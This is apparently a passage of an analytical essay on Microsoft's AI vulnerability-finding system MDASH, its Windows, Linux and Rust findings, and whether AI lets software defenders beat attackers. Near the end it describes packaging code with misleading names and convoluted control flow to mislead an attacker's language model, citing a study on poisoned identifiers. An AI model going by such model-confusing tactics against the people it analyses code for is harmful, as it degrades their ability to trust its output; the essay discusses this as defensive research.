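Kim's own remarks suggest that the claim that the system matters more than the model is too simple. He said that a general agent, which runs constantly alongside the specialised ones, catches more than half of the bugs MDASH finds. This doesn't refute the case for the system, because he described these bugs as relatively shallow and the general agent still benefits from the other four stages. But it does suggest that MDASH finds most of its bugs, though perhaps not most of the difficult ones, by asking a capable model a fairly broad question.

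In the missing experiment, Microsoft would give the same models a basic set of tools, without the debates and specialists, and run them on the same code with the same budget. Without that comparison, its results support the milder conclusion of its second post, that systems and models improve in complementary ways. They also support Kim's practical argument in the interview that MDASH is not tied to any one model and can use whichever suits each job. A team can keep the plugins and checks it has built when a better model arrives.

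### From Windows to Linux

The second post listed ten more Windows CVEs, including two with severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. Kim later told the Korean business newspaper ChosunBiz that in four months, MDASH had found the equivalent of 66% of the previous year's Windows vulnerabilities. That is about twice the previous year's pace, from one system. But the figure compares only totals, so it doesn't measure how serious the new flaws were or how many of them people would have found anyway.

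Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reported that Microsoft's October security release was its largest ever. The September release, with nearly 1,000 fixes, was already about ten times the normal size. Microsoft credited language models in general for the number of discoveries, so the totals can't be used to measure MDASH.

Linux is a better check on Kim's claims because outsiders maintain it and decide which fixes to accept. Kim also thought every system had struggled with Linux in the 2024 semifinal. In *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*, Kim (2026) presented the Linux kernel as FORGE's next step after Windows.

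In November, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) described how FORGE researchers used MDASH to investigate the kernel and sent 59 bug reports to its developers. These had led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. These exploits meet a much higher standard than the crash Atlantis found in SQLite, and the accepted fixes show that many of the reports were useful to people with no stake in MDASH. As with Windows, people worked alongside the system, so the figures measure what experts achieved with its help.

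OpenAI's own search of the Linux kernel, also in November, found 948 flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. That total isn't directly comparable to FORGE's 59, which is the number of reports FORGE sent to developers. Two separate searches also can't show whether the model or the system matters more. Testing that would require running both systems on the same version of Linux with the same budget, then swapping their models.

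FORGE also tried Hyenas, a research version of MDASH, on Rust, the programming language Kim had chosen over C for his operating system at Samsung. Rust prevents most memory errors automatically, but programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for the checks themselves. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reported memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries. Code that used only the safe part of the language could trigger some of these errors, which Rust should prevent.

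## 2026: Kim's case that defenders can win, and the objections

Attackers had the advantage for Kim's whole career because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to deal with all of them. Nobody could read tens of millions of lines of code closely enough to do that. He now thinks AI can reverse this, because a software company can have agents search all the code it writes and fix the flaws they find before release. In his interview with Microsoft, he called this "the first time where the defender might win this game". He thought attackers would possibly, even probably, lose in the end.

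He was talking about the long term. In August 2026 he told ChosunBiz that attackers were currently adopting AI faster than defenders, who have to deal with regulation, compliance and cost. In a July lecture at South Korea's Financial Security Institute, he had said that AI was dramatically raising attackers' productivity and so changing the speed and scale of attacks, according to Bang Eun-ju's *World AI Security Expert Kim Taesoo* (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

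Kim has not set out his argument step by step. As a reconstruction, it seems to need four premises:

1. Defenders can search the code before attackers do.
2. The defenders' AI finds every flaw that an attacker's AI would find.
3. Defenders write fixes, and users install them, before attackers strike.
4. Defenders can get and afford tools as good as the attackers' tools.

Kim's claim goes further than these premises require. He said he was a "true believer" that systems like MDASH could help eliminate all vulnerabilities, but to beat an attacker who relies on AI, defenders only have to remove the flaws that the attacker's AI would find.

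### Who sees the code first

The premise that defenders can search first holds best for new software with private source code. Microsoft can read the source of Windows, while most outsiders have only the compiled program, which is harder to analyse. Kim said any Microsoft employee can run MDASH from a laptop, and that teams very frequently scan their code with it or something like it before certain releases. He did not say how many flaws this had caught in time.

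MDASH's public record consists mostly of flaws in software that people were already using, including the Windows CVEs, the Linux bugs and the memory errors in Rust's libraries. Attackers had the same chance to find those flaws, in some cases perhaps for years. Finding an old flaw is still worthwhile, but defenders benefit only once users have the fix.

Defenders of open-source software often have no head start. Many projects develop in public, so an attacker can read a change as soon as the maintainers' colleagues can. The fix can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong, and attack the machines that still run the old one.

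Many organisations also depend on programs whose source code they don't have. A hospital can't check the source code of a scanner it bought ten years ago, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Kim mentioned that many Windows device drivers come without source code. In such cases the defender and the attacker start from the same compiled file.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

A defender can find nearly everything and still lose. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender's search finds 96 of them, which is the rate MDASH achieved on past flaws in the Common Log File System driver. If an attacker has a probability *a* of finding each of the *k* flaws that remain, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is

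1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

With four flaws left and *a* at 50%, that comes to 94%. With one flaw left, it is still 50%. Many real flaws are useless to an attacker, and these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why high recall doesn't prove that defenders can win.

The 50% is the most important assumption here. If attackers use the same models in much the same way, they will probably miss most of the flaws the defender missed, and *a* will be close to zero. Kim's argument therefore depends more on how differently the attacker searches than on how many flaws the defender misses.

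An attacker can search later than the defender, with newer models that will find flaws the earlier scan missed. When Microsoft gave MDASH newer models, it solved up to 23 of the 52 CyberGym tasks that it had previously failed. The defender can also scan again with newer models, but by then the software is in use and the defender has lost the head start.

Human attackers also search differently, and they can look for the two kinds of flaw that Kim says agents still handle badly. One is the side channel. For example, a program might take slightly longer to reject a password when the first few characters are right, which lets an attacker guess it piece by piece. Every line of the code may be correct, so an agent has to work out how the program performs when it runs to find the flaw. Kim considers this very difficult.

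The other kind is a departure from a formal specification. For example, a specification might require a server to check a signature before accepting a message, but the code might do these steps in the wrong order. Kim explains that models are good at loose, unstructured material, while specifications use very exact wording, and the agent has to keep both in view at once. Such a flaw also may never crash the program, so the kind of proof MDASH provides with a broken PDF file isn't available.

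If attackers' agents are equally bad at finding these flaws, defenders can still beat attackers who rely on AI alone. But the best-funded attackers employ skilled people who find side channels and specification errors without AI. Kim's hope of eliminating every vulnerability is too ambitious for the systems he describes.

### Whether the fix arrives in time

Defenders who find a flaw first still have to get the fix onto users' machines before anyone attacks. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs millions of websites, and word leaks before the fix is ready. An attacker who knows roughly where the flaw is can immediately use AI to search for it. Large organisations might restrict access to their sites until they install the update, but a small business with an old website and nobody to maintain it could remain exposed for months.

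Kim Ki-chan (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea's *An Era When Anyone Can Hack with One Command* that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years to about minus eight hours, which means that on average the attacks came before the disclosure. The figure shows that quick patching often can't help, because the attacker found the flaw first. But it can only cover flaws that attackers exploited, and a few attacks long before disclosure can pull the average below zero, so it doesn't show that users usually have no time to install a fix.

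Someone also has to write the fixes. FORGE's 59 Linux reports led to 38 accepted fixes, a manageable number. OpenAI's search of the kernel cost about $1,270 per flaw, so many more groups can afford to search it and send reports to the same maintainers. Volunteers run many smaller projects. Even Kim's Georgia Tech group was still waiting in March for replies to six of its ten Atlantis reports.

Kim's answer to part of this problem is that MDASH checks its findings before a person sees them. In a July keynote at the CODEGATE hacking contest in South Korea, he said that more than 90% of the bugs it had found were real security threats (Kim Ki-chan, *No More Wasted Developer Time*, 2026). If that rate holds on other people's code, maintainers will waste little time on false positives. But a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one, because someone has to write, test and release a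 patch.

Microsoft is also trying to help its customers decide what to fix first. Kim said MDASH passes its findings to another Microsoft system, Project Perception, which checks whether a flaw exists in the software an organisation runs and accounts for the layout of its network. The organisation may then not have to treat every flaw as an emergency, although it still has to install the updates.

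Like Kim, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose views Hwang reported in DigitalToday, expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. But he warned that break-ins could persist for the next few years, and that cars, refrigerators and old financial systems could be attacked repeatedly because they are slow or impossible to update. This seems a better forecast than Kim's because it allows for a long and damaging period in which new software is much safer and old software is much easier to attack.

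### Whether defenders have equal tools

In his remark to ChosunBiz, Kim admits that defenders don't yet use AI as readily as attackers do. A criminal group can start using it right away, but a bank may need legal approval before it lets an outside company's model read its code, and then has to show its regulator that the tool is safe.

At CODEGATE, Kim sounded more optimistic. He said that DARPA's earlier contests in self-driving cars and robotics took more than ten years to lead to commercial products, whereas systems that find and patch flaws had entered the core workflows of large technology companies and open-source projects within six months of AIxCC. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft and Google have the staff, money and source code to adopt such systems quickly, while most of the organisations that attackers target have none of these.

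The cost of finding vulnerabilities is falling. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a Microsoft model built to find them. Kim's team supplied data from past scans and advised on its training. Together with GPT-5.4 in MDASH, the model scored 96% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, at nearly half the computing cost. Lower costs help with only one of the three obstacles Kim named. They don't shorten compliance reviews, and cheap models will also help attackers who can get them.

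At the Financial Security Institute, Kim said that new models and techniques will keep appearing, so organisations need security arrangements flexible enough to absorb them, unlike the rigid ones of the past. This is sensible advice, but banks must also comply with regulations, which limit how flexible they can be.

### Dawn Song's objection

DigitalToday reports that experts disagree about which side AI favours. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the case against Kim's view. She argues that the same abilities serve both sides, since a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an intruder. But the two sides' tasks remain unequal, because defenders have to fix everything and pay more to do it.

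The AI's mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails loses a little computing time and can usually try again. A defender whose patch is wrong may take a hospital's records offline, or leave the flaw open while believing it is fixed. Defenders therefore have to pay for testing and human review, which don't get cheaper as quickly as the models do.

Kim does not respond to Song in the Microsoft interview, and neither ZDNet Korea article about his July talks reports a reply. His closest answer is his point about searching before release. Even if both sides have the same tools, defenders who use them before release can remove vulnerabilities that attackers would have found later.

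That is a good answer for a new program from a well-funded company. It fails for software already in use, where the defender can no longer act first and must also pay for updates. Song's objection is therefore stronger today, because nearly all the software people depend on is already in use. Kim's argument will become stronger if companies replace or thoroughly rescan that software faster than attackers can search it for vulnerabilities.

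### What Kim wants to build next

Kim's research plans address several of these weaknesses. His main project is to generate exploits automatically. MDASH usually stops at a crash, which doesn't show whether an attacker could take control. An exploit would show this, so developers with hundreds of reports could start with the most dangerous.

Exploits would also help to test patches. A system would apply its patch, run the exploit again and check that the attack no longer works. Kim calls this an objective measure of a patch, and a better measure is needed, since 16% of Atlantis's patches in the AIxCC final were wrong. But it would be incomplete, because a patch might block one exploit while leaving another route to the same flaw. The system would need several different exploits, and the patched program would still have to pass its ordinary tests.

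Kim also wants to scan programs without their source code. The compiler that turns source code into a program usually discards variable names and much of the structure that makes code readable, so an agent has to reconstruct what the program does from machine instructions. If this works well, a company could check a driver whose maker won't share the source, although it might still need the maker to supply a fix.

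His third idea is to write or package software so that it confuses an attacker's language model. Programmers have long used obfuscation, disguising code to make it harder to analyse. Kim says AI is already extremely good at unpacking the compressed code that many companies ship. He suggests adding more complicated control flow (the order in which a program's steps run) or choosing misleading symbol names. The defender would scan the clean version and release the disguised one, so the attacker's AI would find fewer vulnerabilities than the defender's.

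In the *Poisoned Identifiers* study, wrong names survived a model's reconstruction, which offers some support for this idea. But Kim hopes only to slow the attacker's analysis. Open-source projects could not use the method without giving up readable code, and it would also hinder independent researchers who look for flaws in order to report them.

Attackers could use all three techniques. A tool that turns a flaw into an exploit would give users less time to install each fix. Better analysis of compiled programs would reduce the advantage Microsoft gets from keeping its source code private. Malware writers already disguise their code and could learn to confuse the AI that defenders use to examine it.

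Microsoft can limit who uses its own tools, but nobody can recall a system that has been publicly released, as Atlantis and the other AIxCC finalists have been. Open tools let a small project check its own code at little cost, but they also let an attacker run the same check on every project that hasn't done so. Whether a release helps more than it harms depends largely on how many maintainers have time to use it, and the slow replies to Kim's own group suggest that many may not.

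### Jobs, South Korea and regulation

Kim told Microsoft that FORGE's goal was to automate vulnerability research completely, and he described MDASH as giving developers automated penetration tests. Specialists normally carry out these tests by trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Kim said little about what would happen to those specialists. At CODEGATE, he compared AI to a baby with superpowers, which suggests that he still sees a need for experts to build the controls around it. He pointed out that models able to solve olympiad problems can still fail at simple tasks such as finding particular letters.

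When Kim lectured at the Financial Security Institute, its head, Park Sang-won, said that as AI threats develop, it becomes more important to have security staff with the expertise to make the final judgement.

Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2025 that South Korea's security industry needed to grow. Kang Eun-sung, a professor at Seoul Women's University, made the same case a year later in *Security Industry Growth Must Return to the Agenda in the AI Era* (2026), after a run of break-ins. Kang counted more than 40 incidents in the financial sector since 30 September, when hackers stole personal data from a bank. Airlines, hospitals, retailers and public companies had also suffered attacks. The count suggests that many Korean organisations are far from able to search all their software and fix it in time, though it doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

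Kim has said that regulation slows defenders down. In the Microsoft interview and the published accounts of his July talks, he takes no position on whether governments should regulate AI models that can find and exploit flaws, or restrict who may use them.
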